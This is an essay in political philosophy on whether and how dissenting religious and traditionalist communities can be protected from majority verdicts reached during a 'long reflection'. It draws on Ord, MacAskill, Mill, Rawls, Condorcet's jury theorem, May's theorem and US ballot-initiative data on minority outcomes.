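# Protecting Dissenting Communities from the Majority Verdicts of a Long Reflection

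## What a long reflection is and whom its verdicts could override

A long reflection is a proposed period, lasting at least centuries, in which humanity, already safe from catastrophe, works out what is of value before taking steps it cannot undo. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have done the most to promote the idea, and neither assumes that everyone will agree by the end. This raises the question of what would happen to religious, traditionalist and other communities if most of humanity acted on a conclusion they still thought wrong, and what anyone could promise them beforehand.

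### The proposal

Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) is about existential risk, the risk that humanity loses its long-term potential through extinction, unrecoverable collapse, or permanent dystopia. He puts the chance of that over the next hundred years at one in six and proposes a strategy in three phases. Humanity first reaches existential security, where the risk is low and stays low. It then undertakes the long reflection, and only afterwards sets about achieving its potential. In the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews summary of the book, achieving that potential might mean a galactic civilisation that lasts for trillions of years and takes its ethics from the reflection.

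Ord hopes the second phase will end in "a final answer" about which future is best. This may be a true answer or, if moral questions have none, one that people would converge on under ideal reflection. If reason can't resolve some disputes, he would settle for the "best possible conciliation" between the remaining views; in a note he discusses deals that would divide the galaxies among worldviews. A blogger who went through these passages in *Reading List Preview* (2022) questions Ord's use of "we" throughout. Ord compares the long reflection to the Renaissance, in which most people alive at the time took no part. A long reflection could likewise be carried out by whoever happened to join in. The blogger worries that these participants might have little sympathy left for people who disagree with them if they came to think that the disagreement was due only to a lack of reflection.

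*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects passages from two 2018 interviews in which MacAskill described a grander version. He imagined perhaps 10 billion people debating what is of value for 10,000 years, and in the second interview he suggested a million years. He wanted as little lock-in as possible during that time. Lock-in is a state in which changing certain values or institutions has become impossible or prohibitively difficult. Ord guesses more modestly that the reflection would take centuries or longer. He asks only that humanity be confident enough in the broad shape of its aim before each bold and possibly irreversible step, not that it finish thinking before it acts.

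MacAskill has since described the long reflection as one of several proposals for an intermediate state he calls "viatopia". *Viatopia* (2026), his essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, defines this as a society that is heading for one of the best futures open to it, though it may not yet know what such a future looks like. He contrasts the idea with utopianism, which picks an end-state and aims at it, and with the piecemeal approach of fixing the most urgent problem and then the next. His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes keeping many futures possible, arranging debate so that better arguments win over time, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. That stability protects dissenters if the arrangements treat them well, but it also makes arrangements that treat them badly harder to change.

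### Four kinds of verdict

A dissenting community is a group with shared values, religious or not, that rejects the majority's conclusion. How much it has to fear depends on what the majority does with that conclusion. At one extreme, the majority doesn't act on it. For example, most people might come to believe that a life of prayer is wasted, but leave the monasteries alone. The monks have lost an argument, but nobody has wronged them, and they can go on praying and arguing.

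But if the majority turns the belief into a rule that binds everyone, the rule can forbid what a community considers a duty or require what it considers a sin, and a majority gives up very little by banning things it never wanted. Such pressure can change what people believe as well as what they do, as it did within a few generations in the Mormon Church. Polygamy was a defining and religiously endorsed practice of the church until the United States government pressed it hard to stop. In 1890 the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons today disapprove of polygamy. One may well think the outcome good, but it came about through government pressure rather than argument.

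A third kind of verdict doesn't require anyone to do anything, but it uses resources that belong to everyone. In MacAskill's example of a compromise, one part of civilisation pursues art and flourishing while other parts devote themselves to pure bliss. A community that finds the pursuit of bliss grotesque can stay out of it, but can still complain that its share of the common resources was used for it. The strength of that complaint depends on how much is left. If the majority takes a tenth of the reachable galaxies, the dissenters are in roughly the same position as taxpayers who dislike a particular museum, but if it takes all of them, the dissenters lose any chance to build what they think is worth building.

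The fourth kind is the irreversible act, such as remaking the human genome or sending out settlers whom nobody can call back. A rule or a use of resources can also be irreversible, and is worse when it is. People who lose an ordinary vote, such as one on the tax rate, can campaign again at the next election, and the winners know it. When the decision is irreversible, neither the losers nor their descendants can undo it, and evidence that they were right comes too late to help. The verdicts that matter most here are therefore those that people carry out by spending common resources or acting irreversibly, and from now on "verdict" alone means these. Binding rules matter almost as much, because a rule that lasts long enough can change a community irreversibly.

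Refusing to decide still favours somebody, because every procedure has a default outcome that takes effect if no decision is made. Deadlock benefits a community that wants the human body left as it is, but every year of it sets back a community that believes humanity has a sacred duty to spread life to the stars. The first community wants it to be nearly impossible for majorities to act, while the second might want it to be easier.

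### Why dissent would probably remain

The problem might resolve itself over ten thousand years. Much moral disagreement rests on disagreement about facts. For example, two people may differ over legal euthanasia because they predict different consequences. Very capable AI advisers could clear up such disputes, along with plain errors of reasoning. People with very different outlooks also already agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good.

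In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill explain why they do not find this reassuring. Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so agreement about them is little evidence of agreement about purposes. Once everyone has plenty, people turn to what they want for its own sake, and there they disagree. Someone who values pleasure and someone who values satisfied preferences both want a cure for malaria. With enough technology, the first might aim at a state of undifferentiated bliss, in which the second would see hardly anyone left to have preferences. The closeness of people's views today is not good evidence that they would stay close, since people have reflected so little. Two walkers who leave the same spot in different directions are still close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. If reflection is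 like independent random walks from a common origin, the average distance between two walkers grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection leaves them ten times as far apart. Reflection need not be a random walk, though, and the model fails if there is a truth that draws people's views toward it.

Their main argument therefore considers both possibilities. If moral realism is correct, there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks. These truths may well be strange, even alien, to most people, and knowing them need not motivate anyone to act on them. According to externalism, a person can sincerely believe that something is right and feel no motivation to do it. Internalism holds that moral belief does bring motivation, but then people who like their lives as they are have a reason to avoid learning the truth. If realism is instead false, and what is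 right for me depends on what I would want after reflecting in the way I favour, then you and I need not reach the same conclusions. We start from different intuitions, and we also differ over how to reflect, including how much weight to give simplicity against a strong gut feeling and how far we are willing to depart from our present selves. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians, committed to maximising happiness, would still have to agree on which experiences are best, out of a vast range that nobody has yet had.

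This argument is about likelihood, and Moorhouse and MacAskill use a demanding standard. They ask whether most people with power would converge on the correct view precisely enough to bring about a near-best future, and whether they would care enough to do so. A long reflection could end with much less agreement; the Notre Dame review reads Ord as looking for enough consensus rather than complete consensus. But dissent would survive if even one community still disagreed. Even in the hopeful scenario of broad convergence, which the Forethought essay advises people to act on, only "a reasonably high fraction" of humans converge. The rest would face a larger and more confident majority than any in history.

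Some of the rest will never have accepted the terms of the argument, so they will not have lost it. Many people, the essay suggests, would accept guidance only from a reflection that holds certain starting points fixed, such as a particular religious faith. Others would regard the person they might become after a million years of thought as a stranger with no authority over them. More time and better arguments would not obviously persuade either group.

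Survey evidence supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. The World Values Survey has polled representative samples in many countries since 1981. Across the 76 countries with at least two rounds of data up to 2022, national averages moved apart on 27 of 40 questions about values. The spread between countries grew by 141% on how justifiable people think homosexuality is, and by 61% on euthanasia. Between each country's first and latest surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. But neighbouring countries grew more alike, and the worldwide divergence has slowed. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention the finding but caution that they had not vetted it, and that results of this kind depend on which values one chooses and how one weights them. The data also show no general trend in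 disagreement within countries, which limits their relevance here because a dissenting community usually lives inside a larger society. And although four decades of schooling, trade and television did not make the world agree, nobody designed those decades as a reflection.

### Who keeps the reflection going

In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Felix Stocker doubts that anyone could keep a long reflection going without force. If the first group to settle the galaxy would gain enormously, each group has a selfish reason to leave before the reflection ends, and each knows that the others do too. The likelier it looks that some group will leave early, the less the others gain by waiting, which makes them likelier to leave as well. Stocker concludes that only authoritarian institutions could hold everyone back, and that creating them would mean making one of the very decisions the reflection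 was meant to examine. He adds that the reflection may have no single answer to find. Borrowing from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he notes that classical and Christian ideals are both admirable and have long been entangled, yet remain unreconciled after two thousand years.

This worry is especially serious for dissenting communities, because an authority strong enough to stop a rich and impatient faction from launching its ships is also strong enough to impose a verdict on a village.

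Proponents can reply that the reflection would forbid much less than Stocker fears. The researcher Michael Aird, writing as MichaelA, answered a similar objection about totalitarian world government in 2020. He said people would have to refrain only from acts that might turn out to be major, irreversible mistakes, and could go ahead with minor acts and acts that everybody is confident are good. Ord says that life and progress in most areas would not be put on hold. He also suggests milder measures than prohibition, such as delaying a choice that would close off many others or requiring a large supermajority for it. Aird adds that a world which had reached existential security would already have found some way to stop lone actors from wrecking everything. That is a fair point, but it means the power to stop them would exist, and somebody would have to decide which acts count as irreversible.

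Another objection, from liberal political theory, is that the proposal sounds liberal in the abstract but could become illiberal in practice. Free societies grow, and growth brings wider changes. An economy growing at 3% a year is more than 350 times larger after two centuries. A reflection of that length could prepare for so great a change only by preventing it, perhaps by banning space settlement or AI development. If elections, markets and open argument already count as the reflection, it is hard to see what the proposal adds. An AI might instead do all the reflecting in an hour. If its conclusions were far from what people believe, society would have to either obey them or treat them as one more contribution to the debate, which people might ignore.

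MacAskill answers the last version fairly clearly in interviews. He called it reckless to tell AI systems to find out what is right and then do it, and preferred that they supply arguments while people make the judgements, at least for a very long time. In the terms used above, the AI's conclusions would be beliefs with no force behind them. The proponents' position on growth is weaker. They can allow growth, most of which a later generation could redirect, and hold back only the few acts it could not reverse. But as a society becomes richer and more capable, more of its ordinary business becomes irreversible.

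### An invented example

A hypothetical case with invented figures can help test the possible guarantees. After a long reflection, 83% of humanity accept the verdict that every newborn should be cognitively enhanced. Another 15% are mildly opposed; they would vote against it but would not mind much if they lost. The remaining 2%, a traditionalist community, believe that redesigning a child's mind is a grave wrong. In a world of ten billion people, that community has 200 million members. If no decision is reached, newborns stay as they are.

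The verdict binds everyone, and its effect on each child is irreversible. The community stands to lose more than a practice, since its next generation would grow up with minds made to other people's specifications. The majority also has a serious case, because it believes that unenhanced children will be left behind, and those children have no vote. A head count shows 17% against but doesn't distinguish the 15% who object but care little from the 2% who are appalled.

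The community might even lose before the vote. MacAskill has imagined that intellectually augmented people would do part of the reflecting, and Stocker objects that whether to augment people at all is one of the main questions such a reflection would have to consider.

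## Reasons to protect people whom the reflection finds mistaken

Suppose the 83% in the invented example have discovered through the long reflection that morality requires enhancing every newborn, and the traditionalists who refuse are wrong. Why should anyone leave the traditionalists free to act on their mistake, particularly when children will live with the result? A guarantee that protects dissenters only because they might be right gives them little protection in this case, which is the one they have most reason to fear.

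There are broadly three kinds of reason to protect people whom the reflection finds mistaken. The majority may not know what it thinks it knows, it may owe people some room even when they are wrong, and people who expect to lose everything will fight.

### How much a large majority proves

John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument from doubt in chapter 2 of *On Liberty* (1859). People who suppress an opinion deny that it is true, but they may be mistaken, and they have no authority to settle the question for everybody else. Mill wrote that "all silencing of discussion is an assumption of infallibility." He argued that censors who claim to judge only whether an opinion is harmful still assume they are infallible, because its harmfulness is as open to dispute as its truth.

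Mill was writing about discussion, and the majority in the example could accept all of this. It could let the traditionalists preach against enhancement for ever while it enhanced their children. To protect what people do as well as what they say, the argument must add that talk alone cannot test some opinions. If enhancement destroys something valuable that nobody can describe beforehand, the evidence will be the difference between enhanced and unenhanced people, and a verdict that covers every newborn removes that comparison. A majority that wants to discover its mistakes therefore has a reason to leave some people unenhanced, but it needs only enough for a decent sample, which may be far fewer than 200 million.

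The majority can also argue that more than eight billion people have thought about the question and reached the same answer, which looks like strong evidence. The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet made this argument precise in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sets out his result. Suppose a group votes between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, and voters are right or wrong independently of one another, then the probability that the majority is right rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches certainty. If each voter is right with probability 0.55, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 more than 99.9% of the time.

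With ten billion voters, the theorem would make even a bare majority practically infallible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls that conclusion untenable and suggests treating it as an argument against the premises. Independence is the weaker of the two premises. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another's votes, but it doesn't make their errors independent, because the voters may share evidence, concepts, methods and even the temperature of the room. If one voter is wrong, it is more likely that the shared evidence was misleading, and so that others are wrong too.

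A small invented model shows how much shared error matters. Suppose everyone learns from the same source, perhaps a common school curriculum or a single family of AI advisers. On 70% of questions the source is sound, and each person has a 0.7 chance of being right. On the other 30% it misleads, and the chance falls to 0.2. Each person's average chance of being right is 0.55, but a majority of 101 people is right only about 70% of the time, and a majority of ten billion does no better, because extra voters can't correct an error they all share. The larger majorities in this model are also the mistaken ones, since about 80% of people back the wrong answer when the source misleads, while about 70% back the right answer when it is sound.

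The example reflects a general problem with treating votes as independent. Doing so requires holding fixed whatever the voters have in common, and in some of the resulting situations most people will go wrong. Dietrich (2008) argued that no notion of probability justifies Condorcet's two premises together. Versions of the theorem with weaker premises still hold, and support the more modest claim that larger groups tend to judge better than smaller ones. A majority of 83% is therefore some evidence, but how much depends on how its members came to agree.

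A long reflection could easily produce agreement that is weak evidence of truth. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill 2025) says that biased training of AI advisers might lead people to convenient conclusions, for example that digital minds are tools with no moral claims. Their companion essay on convergence for Forethought adds that people with unusual moral views risk disapproval and find it harder to trade and cooperate, and that some ideas may be so catchy that most people who consider them adopt them, true or not. However, it also expects people to use AI advisers with different training and personalities, which would restore some independence. A community that runs its own schools and consults its own advisers also adds independence. But if its members all defer to the same elders, their 200 million votes may provide little more evidence than the elders' votes alone.

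Proponents of the long reflection should find it hard to dismiss this kind of doubt, because their own case rests on it. Joshua Stein's review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* calls it, at its best, an exercise in not knowing. MacAskill argues in the book that people today should not impose their values on later generations, who may disagree and will probably have more insight. The same argument applies to the generation that ends the reflection, since it will have successors too. Still, doubt alone doesn't favour the dissenters, who may also be wrong. Leaving a child unenhanced may be as hard to undo as enhancing one.

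### Conscience and justification

The remaining answers are compatible with the majority being right. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), the political theorist Chandran Kukathas holds that the worst fate a person might have to endure is being unable to avoid acting against conscience. He thinks people's basic interest is in not having to embrace, or become implicated in, ends they find repugnant, and that being able to live the life they would choose matters less. People have this interest even when their conscience is mistaken. If the law compels a mother to hand over her newborn to have its mind redesigned, and she mistakenly believes this is a grave wrong, she has still had to take part in something she finds repugnant.

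In a post on the blog Crooked Timber, *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), the philosopher Eric Schliesser uses a weaker version of Kukathas's point against MacAskill. He says that torture or a conviction for a murder one didn't commit may be worse than violating one's conscience, but that violating one's conscience is at least very bad. He observes that MacAskill's book, as far as he can tell, never uses the word "conscience". This is odd, since its main example of moral progress is the Quaker campaign against slavery inspired by Benjamin Lay, and conscience played a part in Lay's own writing. MacAskill wants to preserve "a plurality of values", but his reason is to avoid locking in the wrong ones too early. Schliesser argues that taking moral disagreement seriously also requires tolerating people who are closed-minded and averse to moral risk, whereas the values MacAskill hopes will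 guide the future are open-minded and exploratory. Many dissenting communities would not fit that description, and some would not want to.

MacAskill's later work partly addresses this. In *Better Futures* (2025), he says that many moral points of view should be able to flourish in a viatopia, and that he doesn't claim we should maximise the good by any means whatever. But he explicitly leaves aside whether a great future has to come about through a just or legitimate process, and a community's objection would be about that process. Still, conscience alone can't settle the matter, since many slaveholders had untroubled consciences and Lay himself knew that people appeal to conscience hypocritically.

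John Rawls, the American political philosopher, offered a different reason for restraint in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He thought that careful and sincere people would go on disagreeing about the deepest questions because of what he called the burdens of judgement. The evidence is complex and conflicting, people who agree about what is relevant weigh it differently, moral concepts are vague in hard cases, and each person judges from a different experience of life, so a dissenter need not be stupid or dishonest. Rawls hoped for an overlapping consensus, in which people of different faiths and philosophies support the same basic political rules for reasons drawn from their own outlooks. He contrasted this with a truce, which lasts only as long as the balance of power behind it.

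On this approach, the truth of a verdict does not by itself justify enforcing it. Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist political philosophy*, describe the underlying standard of legitimacy, which requires a state to be able to justify its constitution or laws to all the reasonable people it rules, given their diverse values and beliefs. A true verdict can fail that test if a community's own values and beliefs give it no reason to accept the verdict. Other theories of legitimacy protect dissenters less or more. If legitimacy comes from a fair democratic procedure, the vote of the 83% might be sufficient, but if it comes from the consent of the governed, even much milder decisions than this one could be illegitimate.

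The weakness of the Rawlsian answer is that it protects only reasonable disagreement. Ten thousand years of work with AI systems might clear up much of the complex evidence, though probably not the differences in how people weigh it. If the reflection produced an argument that anyone could follow and nobody could fault, rejecting it would start to look unreasonable, and dissenters would lose their protection. By the end, the majority might also regard only the people it had persuaded as reasonable. *Reading List Preview* raises a similar worry about participants who attribute all remaining disagreement to a lack of reflection.

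### The price of taking part

A majority that cares nothing for conscience may still want to offer dissenters guarantees, because communities have to decide whether to cooperate before they know how the reflection will end. Suppose a traditionalist community sees a 90% chance of being overruled, counts being overruled as a loss of 10, and values the peace and prosperity of taking part at 2. Joining is then worth 2 − (0.9 × 10) = −7 to its members, so they will stay out or sabotage the reflection unless they would lose more than 7 by doing so. A guarantee that cut the loss from 10 to 1 would make joining worth 2 − (0.9 × 1) = 1.1.

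In a passage that Schliesser quotes, MacAskill argues that if everyone can be sure nobody will lock in their values, there is less pressure to do so first, and so less danger of a race in which the contestants neglect precautions against an AI takeover or resort to military force. Schliesser objects that this reassurance is too narrow. People may also fear ends that others promote without any lock-in, such as human enhancement, and people who feel unnoticed become indignant. Drawing on Machiavelli and Spinoza, he argues that such indignation leads to political resistance, and worse.

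People who believe in moral truth have a further reason to avoid that fight. In a note in *Better Futures*, Moorhouse and MacAskill see no reason why people with the correct moral views would be more likely to win a contest of force.

But bargaining of this kind protects people in proportion to the trouble they can cause. Two hundred million determined traditionalists could seriously disrupt any world order, which gives them leverage that forty monks don't have. Stocker thought the reflection would need an authority strong enough to hold back every impatient faction, and such an authority might not need anyone's cooperation. Protection that a community wins by being dangerous is also closer to Rawls's truce than to his consensus, since the majority has less reason to keep its word once the danger has passed.

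### What room for error could cost

Tolerating mistaken communities could sacrifice a great deal of value if good futures are a narrow target, as Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in *No Easy Eutopia*. They call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best feasible future. A future falls short of this if a coin toss between the best feasible future and near-term extinction is better than having that future for certain. They conclude that even a world of free, rich and happy people could fall far short. Most people since the invention of farming have lived amid moral catastrophes such as slavery and the subjugation of women, and often the wrong was not obvious even to the victims. Future people could make comparable mistakes about digital minds or the nature of wellbeing, and feel no discontent.

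Their toy model shows how one mistake might lose most of a future's value. In the model, that value is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5, but the average future is worth only about 0.03, and three quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034. A civilisation that scores 1 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth loses nine tenths of the possible value.

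The number of people involved strengthens the objection. Barrett and Schmidt cite a conservative estimate of a hundred trillion expected future people, which is half a million for every member of the invented community. They also set out what they call the stakes-sensitivity argument, which is that considerations such as rights and legitimacy give way to the value of outcomes when enough is at stake, as it is in choices about institutions that shape the long-term future. Most people accept something like this in wartime or a natural disaster. Even the libertarian Robert Nozick allowed that preventing "catastrophic moral horrors" might override property rights. On this view, anyone who would let a community keep its mistake has to explain why respecting its conscience matters more than everything the mistake might destroy.

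One reply is that the harm depends on how far the mistake spreads. If value is proportional to resources well used, a community that controls 2% of all resources and wastes all of them causes a 2% loss, and the future remains close to the best. But if the community can stop everyone else from acting, it can lower one of the factors for the whole civilisation. The narrow target is therefore a much better argument against giving dissenters power over others than against giving them room to live apart.

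An important exception is moral views that add up the good and bad things in the universe separately and cap how much the good can count. Moorhouse and MacAskill show that if a single happy solar system gets most of the way to that cap, and bads count symmetrically, then one solar system's worth of serious wrong can keep an otherwise excellent universe from being even mostly great. Anyone who holds such a view can't treat a terrible enclave as a minor loss just because it is small.

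The objection also applies to the majority. If a good future requires getting five independent questions right, a majority with an 80% chance on each has only about a 33% chance of getting all five. Forcing everyone to follow its answers makes the whole future depend on that one attempt. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a commenter pointed out that a society that aims for the narrow target will probably miss it too, and might do better to improve conditions as it goes. Moorhouse noted in the same discussion that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best could still contain far more joy and freedom than humanity has ever known.

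The route to a great future that he and MacAskill find most promising also depends on minorities surviving. In the Forethought essay on convergence, they place more hope in a few people finding the right view and then bargaining with everyone else than in nearly everybody finding it. Those few might be as rare as one in a million, which would be 10,000 people in a world of ten billion. A majority that suppresses every group it thinks mistaken could easily suppress the one that is right.

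Barrett and Schmidt respond to the claim that high stakes override legitimacy by observing that few theorists think a state can make itself legitimate by doing enough good. They add that a government in a permanent state of emergency should alarm anyone who worries about lock-in, and that free societies are less likely to lock in the wrong values.

Protection can also hedge against the verdict being wrong. Suppose the majority is 90% sure of its verdict and gives the remaining 10% to the dissenters' view. If it devotes all resources to the verdict, and the result would have no value on the dissenters' view, the expected value is 0.90 of the best possible. If it instead reserves 2% of resources for the dissenters, the expected value depends on what they want. If they want only a modest place to live as they think right, such as a valley or a planet, that 2% may achieve nearly everything that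 matters on their view, and the expected value rises to about 0.98. If they want as much of the universe as possible, 2% of resources achieves only 2% of their aims, and the expected value falls slightly, to 0.884. The hedge also works badly for people who think the verdict monstrous wherever anyone carries it out, because a reserve of their own doesn't stop others from carrying it out elsewhere.

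These sums depend on measuring rival moral views on a single scale, and there is no agreed way to do that. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare several methods and find that the more plausible ones give extra weight to views on which value keeps growing with resources. Those methods make a small reserve for easily satisfied communities look less valuable than it does in the example.

The 83% would still give up little by exempting the traditionalists, since 98% of the world's newborns would be enhanced as planned. If the majority is right, most of the harm would fall on the traditionalists' own children, who had no part in the choice.

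## How majority votes treat permanent minorities

The 83% don't have to accept any of these reasons for restraint. If each person has one vote and the larger side wins, they can enhance every newborn without the traditionalists' consent. People have worried about this power since ancient Athens. Popular votes in the United States and Switzerland give some evidence of how often majorities use it, and against whom.

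### Madison, Tocqueville and Mill

James Madison, who helped to draft the United States Constitution, gave the worry about majority oppression its modern form in *Federalist* 10 (1787). He argued that voting can stop a minority from getting something unjust, but not a majority. Madison complained that governments too often decided measures by "the superior force of an interested and overbearing majority". His remedy was a large republic. In a small society, one interest or creed can easily command more than half the votes, and the people who share it can easily act together. A large republic has so many interests that any majority has to be a coalition, whose members will seldom agree on whom to oppress. In *Federalist* 51 (1788) he applied the argument to religion, claiming that having many sects protects each of them.

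Alexis de Tocqueville, a French aristocrat who toured the United States in the early 1830s, was less confident. In *Democracy in America* (1835) he asked where an American wronged by the majority could turn, since the majority formed public opinion, the legislature obeyed it, and the police and juries were drawn from it. In the opening chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill applied the phrase "tyranny of the majority" to social pressure as well as government. Neighbours who disapprove of how someone lives can press him to conform without any law, and this pressure may be harder to escape than legal penalties. On this view, monks whom the majority despises have something to fear even if no law interferes with them.

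### Two faults in majority voting

The phrase covers at least two faults. One is the intensity problem: a vote records which side people are on but not how much they care. Suppose a proposal would benefit 60 people by 1 unit each and harm 40 people by 3 units each. It passes by 60 to 40, although the gains add up to 60 and the losses to 120. Stating the problem requires comparing one person's loss with another's gain, which is hard with money and much harder with sacred duties.

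Even if such comparisons are possible, they protect a small community only when each member stands to lose vastly more than each supporter gains. In the enhancement example, if we count only the 83% in favour and the 2% who are appalled, each traditionalist would have to lose more than 41.5 times as much as each supporter gains for the losses to outweigh the gains. That may well be true of parents who believe they are taking part in a grave wrong. But if the only objectors were forty monks, each would have to lose more than 200 million times as much as each supporter gained.

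The other fault appears only over a series of votes. Suppose 100 people vote on ten proposals, each of which benefits 60 of them by 1 and harms the other 40 by the same amount. Nobody feels more strongly than anyone else, and every proposal does more good than harm. If the 40 losers are chosen at random each time, the average person wins six votes and loses four, and a given person's chance of losing all ten is about one in 10,000. If the same 40 lose every time, each of them ends up 10 worse off and everyone else 10 better off. Those 40 are a permanent minority, a group that keeps losing because the same majority forms each time.

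In their Forethought essay on convergence, Moorhouse and MacAskill describe how a majority in the far future could ban activities or goods that it doesn't especially value but that a minority values highly. For example, most rich countries make it a crime to distribute MDMA and psychedelics, which matter little to most people and a great deal to a few, and which arguably do little social harm. Supporters of these laws would dispute the claim about harm, and they might be right, but a majority that loses so little from a ban has little reason to check. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that such bans could close off the most valuable futures even if power were widely shared. They also warn that people might vote to show loyalty to a social group rather than for good reasons.

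### The case for majority rule

Majority rule has a strong defence in a theorem that the mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952. For a choice between two options, it is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- It always gives a result, possibly a tie, however people vote.
- It treats voters alike, so that exchanging two people's ballots changes nothing (anonymity).
- It treats the options alike, so that if everyone switched sides, the result would switch too (neutrality).
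- It responds to changes of mind. If an option is tied or ahead and one voter moves towards it, that option wins (positive responsiveness).

If the rule treats voters alike, the proof needs to consider only the number of votes on each side. Equal numbers must produce a tie, because swapping the options would have to reverse any winner but would leave the count unchanged. One extra vote must then break the tie, and further votes for the same side can't undo its win.

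Anyone who wants to protect a dissenting community by changing the voting rule must therefore give up one of these conditions. Counting the traditionalists' votes twice would violate anonymity, and requiring two thirds in favour of enhancement would violate neutrality. But the theorem doesn't rebut either complaint about majority voting. Its ballots don't record how strongly people feel, and it covers only one vote at a time, so a rule can meet every condition even if the same people always lose. Neutrality is also less obviously fair when only one option is irreversible.

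The political scientist Nicholas Miller addressed the worry about permanent losers in *Pluralism and Social Choice* (1983) by arguing that majority rule's lack of a stable outcome helps to hold a society together. Groups that lose one vote may well win a later one, so they have a reason to accept defeat. Many theorists saw the same instability as a defect. Suppose three groups of equal size, A, B and C, vote on how to divide 100 among themselves. A and B can take 50 each and leave C with nothing. C can then offer B 60 and keep 40, which both prefer, and A can break up that coalition by offering C an even split. Whatever the division, some majority would prefer another.

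Thomas Christiano, a philosopher who defends democracy as a way of treating people publicly as equals, accepts that it can fail what he calls persistent minorities. A majority may sincerely try to treat a minority well, but by its own idea of good treatment, which the minority never shares. The minority then lives in a world arranged to suit other people's convictions, and Christiano thinks this weakens democracy's authority over them. The traditionalists are in much the same position, since the 83% believe that enhancement would be good for the traditionalists' children too.

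Miller's argument works only while coalitions can shift. In examples like his, every winning group needs a partner, but a bloc of 83% can win alone. A community of 2% can decide a vote only if the rest of humanity divides almost evenly. Coalitions also stop shifting when the same division runs through every issue, so that people who disagree about enhancement also disagree about schools, taxes and space settlement. The same happens when people won't bargain. A group may trade its vote in a dispute over money but refuse to compromise on what it considers a duty.

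Referendums make bargaining even harder. Vatter and Danaci (2010) point out in *Mehrheitstyrannei durch Volksentscheide?* ("Majority tyranny through popular votes?") that members of a parliament can take turns supporting one another's causes, while millions of separate voters cannot.

A successful long reflection could make permanent minorities more vulnerable to majority votes. Madison relied on variety among citizens to keep majorities weak, and a reflection that brought most people to one view would remove much of that variety.

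### Ballots in the United States

Many American states let citizens propose a law by petition and pass it by popular vote, a procedure known as the initiative. *Putting Civil-Rights to a Popular Vote* (Gamble, 1997) examined more than three decades of popular votes in five areas: housing and public accommodations for racial minorities, school desegregation, gay rights, English-language laws and AIDS policy. Voters approved over three quarters of the initiatives that restricted civil rights, compared with a third of all initiatives and popular referendums.

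Restrictive initiatives did unusually well, but these figures don't show how minorities fare in general, because Gamble selected votes about their rights. They may not even show how voters would treat a typical question about rights, since campaigners have little reason to pay for a petition they expect to fail. Later studies of votes on gay rights, which Vatter and Danaci summarise, reached different conclusions about Madison's remedy. Donovan and Bowler looked at 90 votes from 1972 to 1996 and found that the minority did better in places with more people. Haider-Markel and colleagues extended the series to 143 votes up to 2005, found no such effect, and concluded that minorities were more likely to lose these contests than win them.

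Hajnal, Gerber and Louch (2002), in *Minorities and Direct Legislation*, objected that work like Gamble's ignored the vast majority of ballot measures, many of which affect minorities without mentioning them. They used 17 *Los Angeles Times* exit polls from 1978 to 2000, which covered 51 California propositions and 195,019 reported votes. They estimated how likely an otherwise typical voter from each racial and ethnic group was to be on the winning side.

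| Chance of voting for the winning side | All propositions | Issues minority voters called most important | Propositions that targeted minorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 62% | 59% | 71% |
| Black | 60% | 59% | 64% |
| Asian American | 60% | 59% | 56% |
| Latino | 59% | 52% | 40% |

The groups hardly differ across all propositions, but they differ more on those that targeted minorities, which dealt with school busing, English-only ballots, English as the official language, services for illegal immigrants, affirmative action and bilingual education. Hajnal and colleagues put such measures at under 5% of the total, but they list eight out of 128 since 1970, or about 6%, and had full data on only six. Proposition 187, which denied most public services to illegal immigrants, was supported by 63% of white voters and 23% of Latino voters. Proposition 209, which ended affirmative action, passed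 even though 76% of Latino voters, 74% of Black voters and 61% of Asian American voters opposed it.

*Nonwhite Voters Generally On Winning Side In State Initiative Elections* (Public Policy Institute of California, 2001) reports a related analysis of 45 initiatives. It shows a wider gap on measures about race and ethnicity, where whites were on the winning side 64% of the time and Latinos only 32%. Yet in a survey the year before, 69% of Latinos and 68% of whites said it was a good thing that a majority of voters could make laws through initiatives. Most Latinos, then, did not see themselves as victims of a system in which they could never win.

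Whites made up 68% of the electorate and could in principle have won every vote, but they didn't. Hajnal and colleagues explain that a white majority can dominate only if whites want something different from everyone else and vote together to get it. On the average proposition, just 61% of white voters took the same side, and their views tended to align with those of other groups. White support for a proposition differed from that of other groups by 9 to 13 points on average, depending on the group, while liberals and conservatives differed by 26. Minority voters thus did well because whites disagreed among themselves and often agreed with them. The voting rule itself gave minority voters no protection if that changed.

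Like votes, win rates also fail to measure how strongly people care about an issue. A defeat over a bond issue lowers the rate as much as a defeat over whether one's children may go to school. A Latino voter who won on most propositions but lost on Proposition 187 might reasonably think that a bad bargain.

Minorities seldom use ballot initiatives to extend their own rights. In *How California uses the initiative process to restrict civil rights*, a newspaper article about their research, Dyck and Lascher (2020) counted 15 Californian initiatives between 1946 and 2016 that aimed to restrict the rights of racial, ethnic, language, sexual or ideological minorities. They found only one that aimed to expand civil rights, an equal opportunity proposal sponsored by the Black political leader Augustus Hawkins, and voters rejected it heavily. The count covers proposals, so it doesn't show how often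 restrictions passed. But it suggests that minorities have more to fear than to hope for from the ballot, at least on questions about themselves. Dyck and Lascher partly blame the intensity problem, and think a simple majority should not be enough to limit a minority's rights.

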